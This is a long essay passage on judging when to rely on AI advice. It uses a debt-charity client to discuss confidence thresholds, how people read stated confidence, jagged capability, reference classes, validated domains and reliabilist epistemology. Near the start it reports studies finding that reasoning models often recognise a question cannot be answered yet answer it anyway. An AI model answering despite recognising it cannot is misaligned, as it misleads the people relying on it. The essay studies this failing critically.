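where $C$ is the number of right answers, $E$ the number of wrong ones, $N$ the number of questions and $\tau$ a chosen threshold. Suppose $\tau$ is Ana's own accuracy, 0.75, and she decides alone whenever the system declines. If she is equally accurate on every kind of question, $U_\tau$ is exactly what she gains by using it. On 200 questions, Split would answer its confident half and get 95 right and 5 wrong, for a gain of (0.25 × 95 − 0.75 × 5)/200, or 10 percentage points. If it answered all 200, she would lose 5 points by always deferring.

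A client who is right only 40 per cent of the time should want Split to answer everything, since even its less reliable answers, which are right 45 per cent of the time, are better than hers. So a single rule for when Split should decline to answer can't suit both clients. The confidence threshold for answering should also be higher if the AI's errors do more harm than the client's own.

Models often answer when they shouldn't. If Ana forgets to mention whether she owns her car jointly, the AI may need to ask before it can recommend anything. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step fail on unanswerable questions. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), such models often show signs in their reasoning of recognising that a question can't be answered, but answer it anyway.

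A refusal doesn't always indicate uncertainty. When models in the ConfidenceBench test refused to recall a word from a well-known book, the reason was usually copyright.

### How people read confidence

Even a well-calibrated statement helps Ana only if she interprets it correctly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, but people's estimates did so with an AUROC of only about 0.60. The token probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

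Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure". Longer explanations made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of confidence). The models are old, but the finding is about readers, so it may well still apply.

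Matching the wording to the model's token probabilities made people's estimates more accurate, but it didn't improve the answers they chose. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. A warning of low confidence would help Ana more if she could then ask one of the charity's human advisers.

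Confidence labels may have little effect. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw one chatbot answer, in most cases with an indication of high or low confidence. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. In separate interviews with eight people, some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others read it as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, which could lead her to skip her own check.

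People rely on answers that don't mention confidence even more than on answers with phrases such as "I'm certain", as Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) note in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They also found that the same bilingual people were more likely to disregard expressions of doubt in Japanese than in English.

Adding doubt to every answer doesn't solve the problem. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports an experiment in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate. It also cites evidence that people respond more to an AI's observed accuracy than to its stated confidence. The charity could therefore replace the AI's percentage with a count from the charity's own files. Ana might then read that the AI was right in 22 of the 40 past cases where it was this confident about a client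 with a changing income.

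## If an AI is reliable on one kind of question, what follows for the next?

A count like that helps Ana only if the 40 cases resemble hers. Perhaps none of those clients owed money to a sister or needed a car for work. In that case, she has to infer how reliable the AI will be on her question from how it did on different ones.

People often infer from someone's skill at one task that they will be good at another, and they are usually right. If an adviser can explain how a court divides the value of a jointly owned house, Ana can assume that the adviser can also subtract rent from a wage, because people learn the simpler skill first and need it for the harder one. Human skills are uneven too, but in ways people have learned to expect. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call an AI model "jagged" only insofar as its pattern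 of strengths and weaknesses differs from the typical human one. By this definition, our experience with people prepares us badly to judge a jagged model.

An AI can learn a harder skill without fully learning the simpler one it depends on. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studied this in an artificial task with two known steps. The first step adds up numbers, and the second combines one of the totals with information carried over from earlier rounds to predict what comes next. Learning the second step gave the network only a patchy version of the first, which explained part of its failures on the second. With large commercial models, researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the model performs them, so it is unclear how much of these models' uneven performance arises this way.

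### The jagged frontier

The idea of a "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, now published in a journal as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). They gave realistic work to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to prompt it.

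About half of the consultants did 18 tasks to develop an idea for a new shoe, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked about 25 per cent faster, and graders scored their answers about 32 per cent higher.

The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that seemed complete, and interview notes with details that changed the answer. Of those working without AI, 84.5 per cent chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those with GPT-4 and the training. The training may have lowered accuracy further, though the difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant.

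So GPT-4 improved the first kind of work and made the second worse, and many of the consultants didn't notice, even though this was their own profession. The AI also made mistakes harder to spot. Graders who didn't know the right brand rated the coherence of the recommendations at 5.9 out of 10 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4, and 7.3 with both GPT-4 and the training. Ratings were higher with AI even for people who had chosen the wrong brand.

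Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the second task to be hard for GPT-4, revising it several times until it was. The experiment therefore shows that such tasks exist and that professionals can fail to recognize them, but it can't show how common they are.

### Are newer models less uneven?

GPT-4 is now a very old model, and its successors may well choose the right brand, but they are still uneven. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) quotes Stanford researchers who point out that AI models can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but "still can't reliably tell time". According to TinyFish (2026), one leading model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people.

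More recent models have similar gaps. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) tested 12 models in 53,100 runs of everyday tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but passed all three identical runs of a task less than half the time. Across the models, failure rates differed greatly between tasks that a person would probably find about equally easy. The systems recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3 per cent of cases, and missed the need to collect a child from school in 79.5 per cent.

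A high overall score doesn't show which model is best for a particular job, either. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) compares models on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 and in mathematics with 170, but it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Epoch then tried six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

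It is harder to say whether the unevenness has shrunk, because researchers have no established measure of it. Morris and colleagues propose an index,

$$J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

where $z_i$ is how many standard deviations the model scores above or below people on task $i$, $\bar z$ is the average of these scores and $N$ is the number of tasks. A model that beats people by the same margin on everything has an index of 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 above people on a mathematics test and 1.02 below them on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, and the index fell to 0.91. That is a real improvement on the weaker task, but two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues offer them only as an illustration.

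Theory also gives a reason to expect unevenness to outlast general improvement. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares the questions an AI can answer to a bridge. The pylons are things the AI knows, and between them it has to interpolate, which is riskier in the middle of a long span. If spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans, so the average span she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If the developer doubles the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. Every crossing is then safer, but she still spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans.

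A test that drew one question from each span would therefore make the AI look safer than its users find it. In the model, people's questions are spread evenly along the bridge. That is probably too pessimistic for ordinary clients, since people also write most about the problems they most often have, but it may be about right for a client with an unusual combination of debts.

### How people generalise from the answers they have seen

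Ana will judge what the AI can do from the few answers she has seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people making this kind of judgment. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

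For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one did not change people's confidence that it could answer the other. When their confidence did change, it changed in fairly predictable ways, which sometimes misled them. For example, after a model worked out an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong.

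A more capable model can give worse results if users overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user sees that the first model is limited and gives it only arithmetic, but is so impressed by the second that she gives it all three kinds of question in equal numbers. The first model then answers every question correctly, while the second answers two thirds of them correctly.

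To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues scored people's expectations with

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b+\alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $b$ is the probability a person assigns to the answer being right, and $\alpha$ is the weight on wrong answers. For someone who relies on a model only when she is at least 99 per cent sure, $\alpha$ is 99, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it then got wrong.

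For a user who needs to be only 50 per cent sure, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models tested, 0.569. At 99 per cent it had the worst, 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. The exact ranking at 99 per cent deserves little weight, because the differences are small and a program trained on the survey supplied people's expectations. The same effect is still plausible with today's models, because a more capable system gives people more impressive answers to generalise from. Ana, for instance, may trust the AI's view of what she owes her sister because she trusts it with court forms, though what she owes her sister is partly a moral question.

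### Reliability falls as tasks get harder

In software work, researchers have measured how quickly AI models become less reliable as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. The model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts it will succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

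For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, the longest METR can reliably measure with its current tasks. The 80% horizon is only about three hours, according to a second-hand report, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Someone who needs the model to succeed four times in five is therefore limited to tasks less than a fifth as long as those it completes half the time.

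Most clients would want better odds than that. A curve of the kind METR fits has the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls. With $h$ at 16 hours and 80 per cent success at 3 hours, $\beta$ is about 0.83. The same curve would give 95 per cent success on tasks of about 27 minutes and 99 per cent only on tasks of less than 4 minutes. These last two figures are an extrapolation. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and the result would depend heavily on its methods.

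Ana can't use these hours to judge how well an AI gives debt advice. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

An AI with a 50 per cent success rate may succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ana would need to know whether her question is one that the AI always gets wrong, and she can't learn that from an average for tasks of similar length.

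### One question, many success rates

The charity could look for past questions more like Ana's, but her question fits many descriptions, each with its own success rate. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. Suppose the charity narrows its 600 test cases by matching one more fact about Ana at a time.

| Description of the case | Cases | AI right | Share right | 95% interval |
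|---|---|---|---|---|
| A debt question | 600 | 540 | 90% | 87–92% |
| ...about insolvency | 240 | 204 | 85% | 80–89% |
| ...from someone whose income changes weekly | 50 | 27 | 54% | 40–67% |
| ...who also owes money to a relative | 6 | 5 | 83% | 44–97% |
| ...and needs a car for work | 1 | 1 | 100% | 21–100% |

Every row accurately describes Ana's question. If people like her choose correctly 70 per cent of the time on their own, the first two rows support deferring to the AI and the third supports deciding alone. The last two describe her question most closely, but they contain too few cases to show which choice is better.

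A common rule of thumb is to use the narrowest class that still has enough cases, which here is probably the 50 clients with changing incomes. But the charity could have added the facts in another order, starting with the car, and reached a different class of about the same size. The charity should narrow the class by facts that affect the AI's errors, not by facts that probably don't, such as the day of the week on which a client wrote. Income clearly matters, since the AI was right about 97 per cent of clients with steady salaries and 55 per cent of the others.

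The charity can also combine the results from a small class with those from the larger class that contains it. If it treats the 54 per cent rate as worth 20 cases of evidence about people with family loans, the estimate for them becomes (5 + 0.54 × 20)/(6 + 20), or about 61 per cent. The number 20 is a judgment, and it should be lower if the AI's accuracy tends to vary a lot between such groups, because the larger class is then weaker evidence about the smaller one. At 61 per cent, Ana would still do better alone, but the margin is too small to be confident of that.

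### Predicting success question by question

Some researchers try to avoid choosing a class by measuring what each question demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe, a set of questions for this purpose. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), ADeLe contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, each rated on 18 kinds of cognitive and knowledge demand. Ratings range from 0 for a negligible demand to above 5 for the most extreme.

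A separate program, called an assessor, learns from a model's past results which combinations of demands the model can handle. It can then estimate the model's chance of success on a new question from that question's ratings alone. A question about Ana's car might need a lot of legal knowledge and only a little arithmetic, and the assessor could draw on results from other subjects with similar demands. The 2025 paper reports that its assessor predicted results well even on tasks and benchmarks it hadn't trained on. That is encouraging because the charity's questions won't be in any public benchmark. But a new benchmark may resemble the old ones more than a message typed at midnight does, and if the ratings leave out whatever makes the AI fail on changing incomes, the assessor won't account for it.

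A model's predictions of its own performance are less dependable. *RPRA* (2026) asked models to predict, before answering, how well they would do. The quality of the predictions varied widely between datasets, and smaller models typically did no better than random guessing. The researchers then gave each model a "report card" of its typical score on each dataset, using the dataset as a reference class.

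*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked a representative model on each of several benchmarks, 20 times per question, whether it would answer correctly. The averaged predictions of many models forecast that model's success better than its own answers did, except in one case where the two were almost equal. Models' predictions therefore seem to reflect which questions are hard for models in general, but little about each model's particular gaps. The charity could poll several models to find generally difficult questions, but it would still need scored cases to find the gaps particular to its own adviser.

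### Drawing a validated domain

The charity therefore has to set the limits of the AI's validated domain, which is the range of questions, users and conditions for which the charity has tested the AI's reliability. It can't test every combination of circumstances, because just six yes-or-no facts about a client produce 64 combinations, and 600 cases would average about nine per combination. It should start with the facts that made the most difference in its tests and include only groups in which the AI clearly did better than the clients would have done without it. On the figures so far, the domain covers clients with steady salaries but not Ana.

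An AI's reliability depends partly on the software it runs in. UA.News reports that in ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56 per cent of the time in one software environment and 38.1 per cent in another. So a test in the charity's office doesn't show that the version on Ana's phone is reliable.

Clients must also be able to tell which side of the boundary they are on. Ana can't answer "Might a court reverse a payment you made to a relative?", but she can answer "Have you paid back any money to your family in the last few years?" The charity should ask questions like the second one before the AI gives any advice, and use fixed rules, not the AI, to decide who goes to a human adviser.

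Suppose a self-employed client who owns his home jointly with his brother asks about insolvency, and the test included no cases like his. The AI's 97 per cent success rate with salaried clients is hardly any evidence that it will advise him well. He shouldn't describe himself as an employee to get past the form. He can still use the AI for parts of the problem on which the charity has tested it separately, such as which documents to bring, and leave the choice itself to an adviser. If a court date means he can't wait, he has to compare the untested AI with his own unaided judgment, and the charity should tell him plainly that it doesn't know which is better.

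Some cases near the boundary will be unclear even to the charity. Gans notes that small changes in wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The charity could therefore submit an unclear case in several wordings and send the client to an adviser if the recommendation changes. If it doesn't change, that would be only weak evidence that the AI is right.

If the charity never tries the AI on excluded clients, it won't learn whether to include them. It can have the AI answer these clients' questions without showing anyone the answers, then score the answers against what the advisers found. Five in six of the charity's clients have steady salaries. If the AI can advise most of them in the meantime, Ana's six-week wait for a human adviser should become much shorter.

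## Can reliance be justified when nobody can follow the AI's reasoning?

The charity could set these limits without knowing how the AI arrives at its recommendations. If a salaried client asks why she should trust it, the charity can answer that it was right in 97 per cent of cases like hers, but it can't explain what happened inside the model. Philosophers disagree about whether that kind of answer is good enough.

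### What makes a system opaque

A system is opaque to a user if she can't inspect its route to an answer or can't follow it in full. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote in 2009 that a process is "epistemically opaque" to someone at a given time if she doesn't know every element of it that matters for justifying the result. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) repeats Humphreys' comparison with a mathematical proof. A mathematician can identify which steps of a proof the theorem depends on, but nobody can do this for every step of a large computation.

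Humphreys thought people could not follow a computation because computers run too fast, and that a person could in principle examine each step if the computation ran slowly enough. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token it writes. A person checking one operation per second would need over 6,000 years per token, and confirming the arithmetic would still not show that the model's advice was right.

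Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, cite the researcher Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three causes of opacity: secrecy, users' lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and nature of machine learning itself. The charity could reduce secrecy by negotiating with the developer, and its lack of technical knowledge by hiring an engineer. The scale and nature of machine learning would still make the system opaque to everyone, including the people who built it.

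Opacity matters less when people can check the answer directly. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) applies Humphreys' term to an AI proof that the mathematician Terence Tao discussed, where nobody can yet recover how the AI reached its result. Mathematicians can still check the proof, but Ana has only a recommendation, which does not prove that insolvency is right for her.

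### Looking inside the system

One way to justify relying on a system is to make it more transparent. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defines this approach by two requirements: someone shows the user how the algorithm got from its input to its output, and she has reasons to believe it took that path. For example, a program called LIME builds a simple model of how a complicated one behaves around a single prediction. If the complicated model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

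Durán and Jongsma object that the explaining program may be opaque too. It may produce a clear chart, but the user still needs a reason to believe the chart matches what the first program did. If a third program provides that reason, the same question arises about it. A chatbot's written account of its own reasoning raises a similar doubt.

The charity can stop this regress by testing the explanation. If, according to an explanation, Ana's changing income decided the recommendation, the charity can enter a steady income, leave everything else the same, and see whether the recommendation changes. This test provides evidence from outside the computation, so the regress argument seems to show that transparency needs outside evidence at some point, rather than that it is useless.

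Even a correct explanation of how an AI system reached its output may not justify believing that output. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on over 1,850 ID photos to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from people with no convictions. Its AUROC was 0.954, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent when they assigned the labels at random, so it had apparently found a real pattern in the original photos. A full account of its workings would show which facial measurements produced each verdict but, as Durán argues, it would not give anyone a reason to believe that a person is a criminal because of his face.

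It might give them a reason *not* to believe it, though. Durán describes another image classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on snow in the background. Anyone who learns this should stop trusting it, however well it scored. Looking inside a system therefore seems more useful for finding faults than for proving reliability. If the charity discovered that a client's first name affected the AI's recommendations, it wouldn't need a trial to know something was wrong.

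Some researchers would avoid opaque systems in medicine and other high-stakes work. Durán and Jongsma reply that this might defeat the purpose of using AI. Their reply holds only where opaque systems do better than transparent ones. If the law sets out who qualifies for a debt scheme in twelve clear rules, an ordinary program can apply them and an adviser can check every step.

### Computational reliabilism

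The alternative is to justify relying on a system with evidence from outside it. This approach comes from process reliabilism, which Goldman proposed in 1979. In its simplest form, this is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Ana is justified in believing that her bus is coming when she sees it, because sight is usually reliable, even if she doesn't know how her eyes work.

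Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018 and called the result computational reliabilism. In the passage that Durán and Jongsma quote, they compare the next results of a reliable process with those of an unreliable process that has been lucky so far. If $N$ means that the next results are trustworthy, $R$ that the process is reliable, and $L$ that it is unreliable but was lucky the first time, their claim is

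$$P(N \mid R) > P(N \mid L)$$

Suppose two systems each answer 9 of 10 yes-or-no eligibility questions correctly. One is right 90 per cent of the time in the long run. The other was guessing and got lucky, since only 1 per cent of guessers would get at least 9 right. Although their records are identical, the first has a 90 per cent chance of answering the next question correctly and the second has 50 per cent.

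To tell such systems apart, Durán and Formanek proposed four reliability indicators, which are kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable:

- verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and with data from the world
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result depends on some arbitrary feature of the model
- a history of successes and failures with the methods it uses
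- the judgment of experts

The inequality sets a very low standard, since a system that is right 51 per cent of the time also has better prospects than a lucky guesser. Ana therefore can't use the inequality to judge whether a system is reliable *enough*. Raz's condition is a more useful standard because it compares the system with how well she would do by deciding alone.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the account to machine learning. A person is justified in believing an output if and only if it was produced by a reliable algorithm, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time. Durán treats reliability as a tendency, not just a past score. A system that has answered only easy questions may have a perfect record without tending to be right across the range of cases it will face.

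### Three types of reliability indicator

Durán now sorts the indicators into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates, data quality and how the software handles errors. The radiation therapy machine Therac-25 gave patients overdoses after inadequate testing. Its error messages were cryptic, its operators had not learned how to respond to them, and it had no backup safety mechanism. Someone could have found each of these signs of unreliability without following the computation.

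The second type, which Durán calls "computer-based scientific practice", concerns whether the system properly uses what people know about its subject. Wu and Zhang's network did well on some technical tests but used no theory or evidence about crime. Durán calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis". By contrast, BenevolentAI, a system for finding new uses for drugs, drew on research that connects genes, diseases and medicines. It helped researchers identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19.

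The third type is what Durán calls the "social construction of reliability", in which other people test, debate and accept or reject the results. After the baricitinib finding, other doctors warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against viruses. The original team largely accepted the concern, and further laboratory testing supported the team's view of the drug. The debate helped to establish which patients the recommendation suited, which neither the system's accuracy nor its medical knowledge had settled.

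Durán holds that good technical performance and sound subject knowledge are both necessary but not sufficient, even together. In another of his examples, a model that predicted pneumonia risk rated patients with asthma as low risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but physicians had wrongly assumed that the model compared patients who received the same care. Something similar could happen at the charity. If its advisers have always seen clients with court letters on the same day, those clients may have done well, and an AI that learned from the files might treat a court letter as a good sign.

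For the charity, the three types of evidence might look like this:

| Type of indicator | An AI built for debt advice | A general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Scores on past cases for each kind of client; the same advice when a client words her question differently | Scores mostly on other subjects; stability on debt questions unknown |
| Subject knowledge | Current insolvency rules; a definition of "affordable" that debt advisers accept | Text about debt from many countries and years; no agreed definition of a good result for a client |
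| Scrutiny by others | Advisers challenge its recommendations; other charities repeat the tests | Heavy public scrutiny of the model, but little of its debt advice |

The general chatbot may still give better advice than the purpose-built system. The table shows only that there is less evidence for it, and the charity could add some of the missing evidence by giving the chatbot the current rules and testing it on past cases. Durán allows that a system that merely analyses data can still justify belief if the relevant experts later assess its outputs against what they know. This suggests that strong evidence of one type can partly make up for weak evidence of another, although Durán gives no method for weighing the types and says their importance depends on context.

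Good indicators in one place may also mean little elsewhere. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. This disagreement shows that a hospital there couldn't simply rely on the American results, though it doesn't prove that Watson was wrong.

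### Which process has to be reliable?

The generality problem, an old objection to process reliabilism, is that the process behind any belief can be described in many ways. When Ana believes the AI's recommendation, she is relying on a language model, on this particular debt adviser, and on a debt adviser used on a phone at midnight without information about one loan. These may have very different success rates, and the theory gives no rule for which rate determines whether she is justified.

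Testing a model alone can give very different results from testing people who use it. In Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, the models looked reliable at naming conditions on their own, but people using the same models did not.

Durán's definition refers to a reliable algorithm, but *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* adds in a footnote that the process also includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain the algorithm. The article also cites the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who argues that any claim of reliability requires a method for choosing the range of cases it covers. The range matters because software that works in one setting can fail in another. The Ariane 5 rocket's navigation software included parts that had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the software to store, and the rocket destroyed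 itself about 37 seconds after launch.

These replies don't give a general rule for identifying the process. Ana may not need one, because her decision largely determines which process matters. It is the one that runs from what she will type to what she will do. She still has to decide which past clients count as similar to her, but this reference class problem arises whenever anyone relies on past cases.

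### Rare errors that change the verdict

Humphreys raised a different objection, that a few terrible errors can destroy confidence in a system even if they barely change its success rate. In one of Durán's examples, a program called NarxCare flagged a woman as misusing prescription drugs because her pets' medicines were listed under her name.

Durán replies that we should trace such an error to the indicator that failed. It may have been inadequate, like a face recognition test that included nobody wearing a mask. It may have been incorrect, as when Wu and Zhang treated accuracy as evidence of a scientific discovery. Or it may have been missing, as with NarxCare, where nobody had checked that the system could distinguish an owner's prescriptions from a pet's. If the error was a random malfunction, Durán thinks we may still consider the system reliable. To find out whether it was random, he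 proposes running the system again under similar conditions, since an identical error would strongly suggest a systematic fault.

A language model needs to be tested on the same message more than once, because it may answer differently each time. If the AI would tell a client to ignore a court letter in 20 per cent of runs with a given message, a single run would miss the fault four times out of five. The charity would need 14 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent.

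Durán's reply may show that the system can still be called "reliable", but a client who loses her home because of an error is no better off if the error was random. Raz's condition addresses this problem more directly because it also depends on how bad the errors are.

### Whose justification is it?

Suppose the charity has tested the AI thoroughly, but Ana found the same system on her own and has never heard of the tests. By Durán's definition, she is justified in believing its recommendation as long as the algorithm is reliable. But she would have believed an unreliable system just as readily, so she is relying on a reliable one by luck, and Raz's knowability condition excludes that kind of luck.

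Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes reliable information from "reflective" knowledge, which requires understanding why a claim is true. Hila argues that language models can provide only reliable information and that people who rely on them too much may stop seeking reflective knowledge. But Hila also says that when rational people can't assess a claim themselves, they should assess the reliability of its source.

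Ana could use Durán's indicators to do that. The AI's reliability affects whether she would in fact do better by following it, and the indicators are evidence that she would. The charity's tests become part of *her* justification when she learns the result and has good reason to trust the charity.

This may seem only to move the novice/expert problem, since judging a system's training data or error handling also takes expertise. Durán admits that people have limited access to some indicators and that indicators can conflict. Outsiders could easily have been misled about Watson for Oncology, for example. Doctors at a leading cancer centre helped to train it, and IBM presented it as more accurate than oncologists, but according to reports that Durán cites, many of the claims about it were exaggerated.

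No single person has to judge everything. Durán points out that physicians and chemists help develop medical systems and that their expertise is essential for assessing them, although they may have little idea how the systems' key features work. Similarly, the charity's advisers could judge whether a budget is realistic without knowing how to program. Ana also needs no expertise to see that a developer's claims about debt advice are unsupported if it has published no tests on the subject.

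### From scientific software to open-ended advice

Most of Durán's examples are programs with a fairly definite job, such as predicting the shape of a protein, and scientists can often check their outputs by experiment. But Ana can ask a chatbot anything. In one conversation, she may ask which scheme she qualifies for, how to tell her sister about the debt, and whether she was wrong to borrow the money. No single success rate covers all three questions, and it isn't clear what would count as a true answer to the last two.

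Durán and Jongsma acknowledge a smaller version of this problem. The original indicators were designed for computer simulations, so some must be adjusted for medical AI and new ones added. Going from medical AI to open-ended conversation is probably a bigger change than going from simulations to medical AI, and it may be too big for the account to cover everything a chatbot does.

The account can still apply to individual tasks. If a form collects the same facts from every client and the AI chooses among four schemes, the AI resembles a diagnostic program, even if the underlying model can do many other things. The charity could then claim that the AI is reliable at choosing schemes without claiming the same about the rest of the conversation. The charity should make this difference clear on the screen, because Ana will see the same confident prose in both.

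### Reliable results don't settle what to do

Durán and Jongsma limit their own argument. They think a doctor can be justified in *believing* a reliable system's result without being justified in *acting* on it. In their example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of a life-threatening infection. Among doctors who accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe, some would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

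Ana's case has the same gap. Suppose the AI reliably predicts that she has a 65 per cent chance of completing a repayment plan. She may think this is a good enough chance of repaying her sister in full, or that a 35 per cent chance of failing after years of payments is far too high. A more accurate prediction would help her, but she would still have to decide whether to accept the risk.

The gap would remain even if Ana could follow every step of the calculation. Durán and Jongsma make a similar point about patients' autonomy. If a medical system offers only the treatment that adds the most years of life, a patient who cares more about avoiding pain loses a choice, whether or not the system is opaque. They recommend that systems show several suitable options, with information about risks. For Ana, the system would show how each option is likely to affect her income, her car and her sister's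 loan.

### Can an AI be an epistemic authority?

An epistemic authority is, roughly, a source that gives someone a strong reason to believe what it says because it is in a better position to know. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems can't be experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. According to *New Publication*, a summary from IBME, a bioethics institute in Zurich, the three allow AI only a weak form of authority in certain contexts. They think a person who uses an AI well can form a hybrid with it that is both an expert and an authority.

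The philosopher Rico Hauswald (2025) defends a more generous view, that a system can be an authority if it performs the function of one for the people who rely on it, even if it has no beliefs or intentions. Mizrahi (2025) replies in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that language models can't be epistemic authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. This seems to treat two of Ana's needs as one. She needs someone who will answer for bad advice, and the charity or the developer could do that. She also needs advice that is likely to be right, which doesn't depend on whether the system can take the blame.

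In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that revising human concepts to fit AI, as Hauswald does, helps much with the important questions.

Patients can't follow their doctors' reasoning, and users can't follow an AI's. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) denies that this shared opacity justifies the same blind trust in both. One reason to agree with her is that a doctor's reasoning is much less opaque to other doctors, who can question it and sometimes stop the doctor, while an AI's computation is opaque to everybody.

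Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy is meant to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that AI is an expert. They also argue that a system may be something like both a scientific instrument and an expert. That seems reasonable, since people trust a thermometer without thinking that it understands heat, but they don't ask it for advice as they would an expert.

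Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI can leave much of this dispute open. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* notes that authority and expertise differ, and that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. Raz's condition requires only that Ana do better with the AI, and it doesn't require expertise or understanding.

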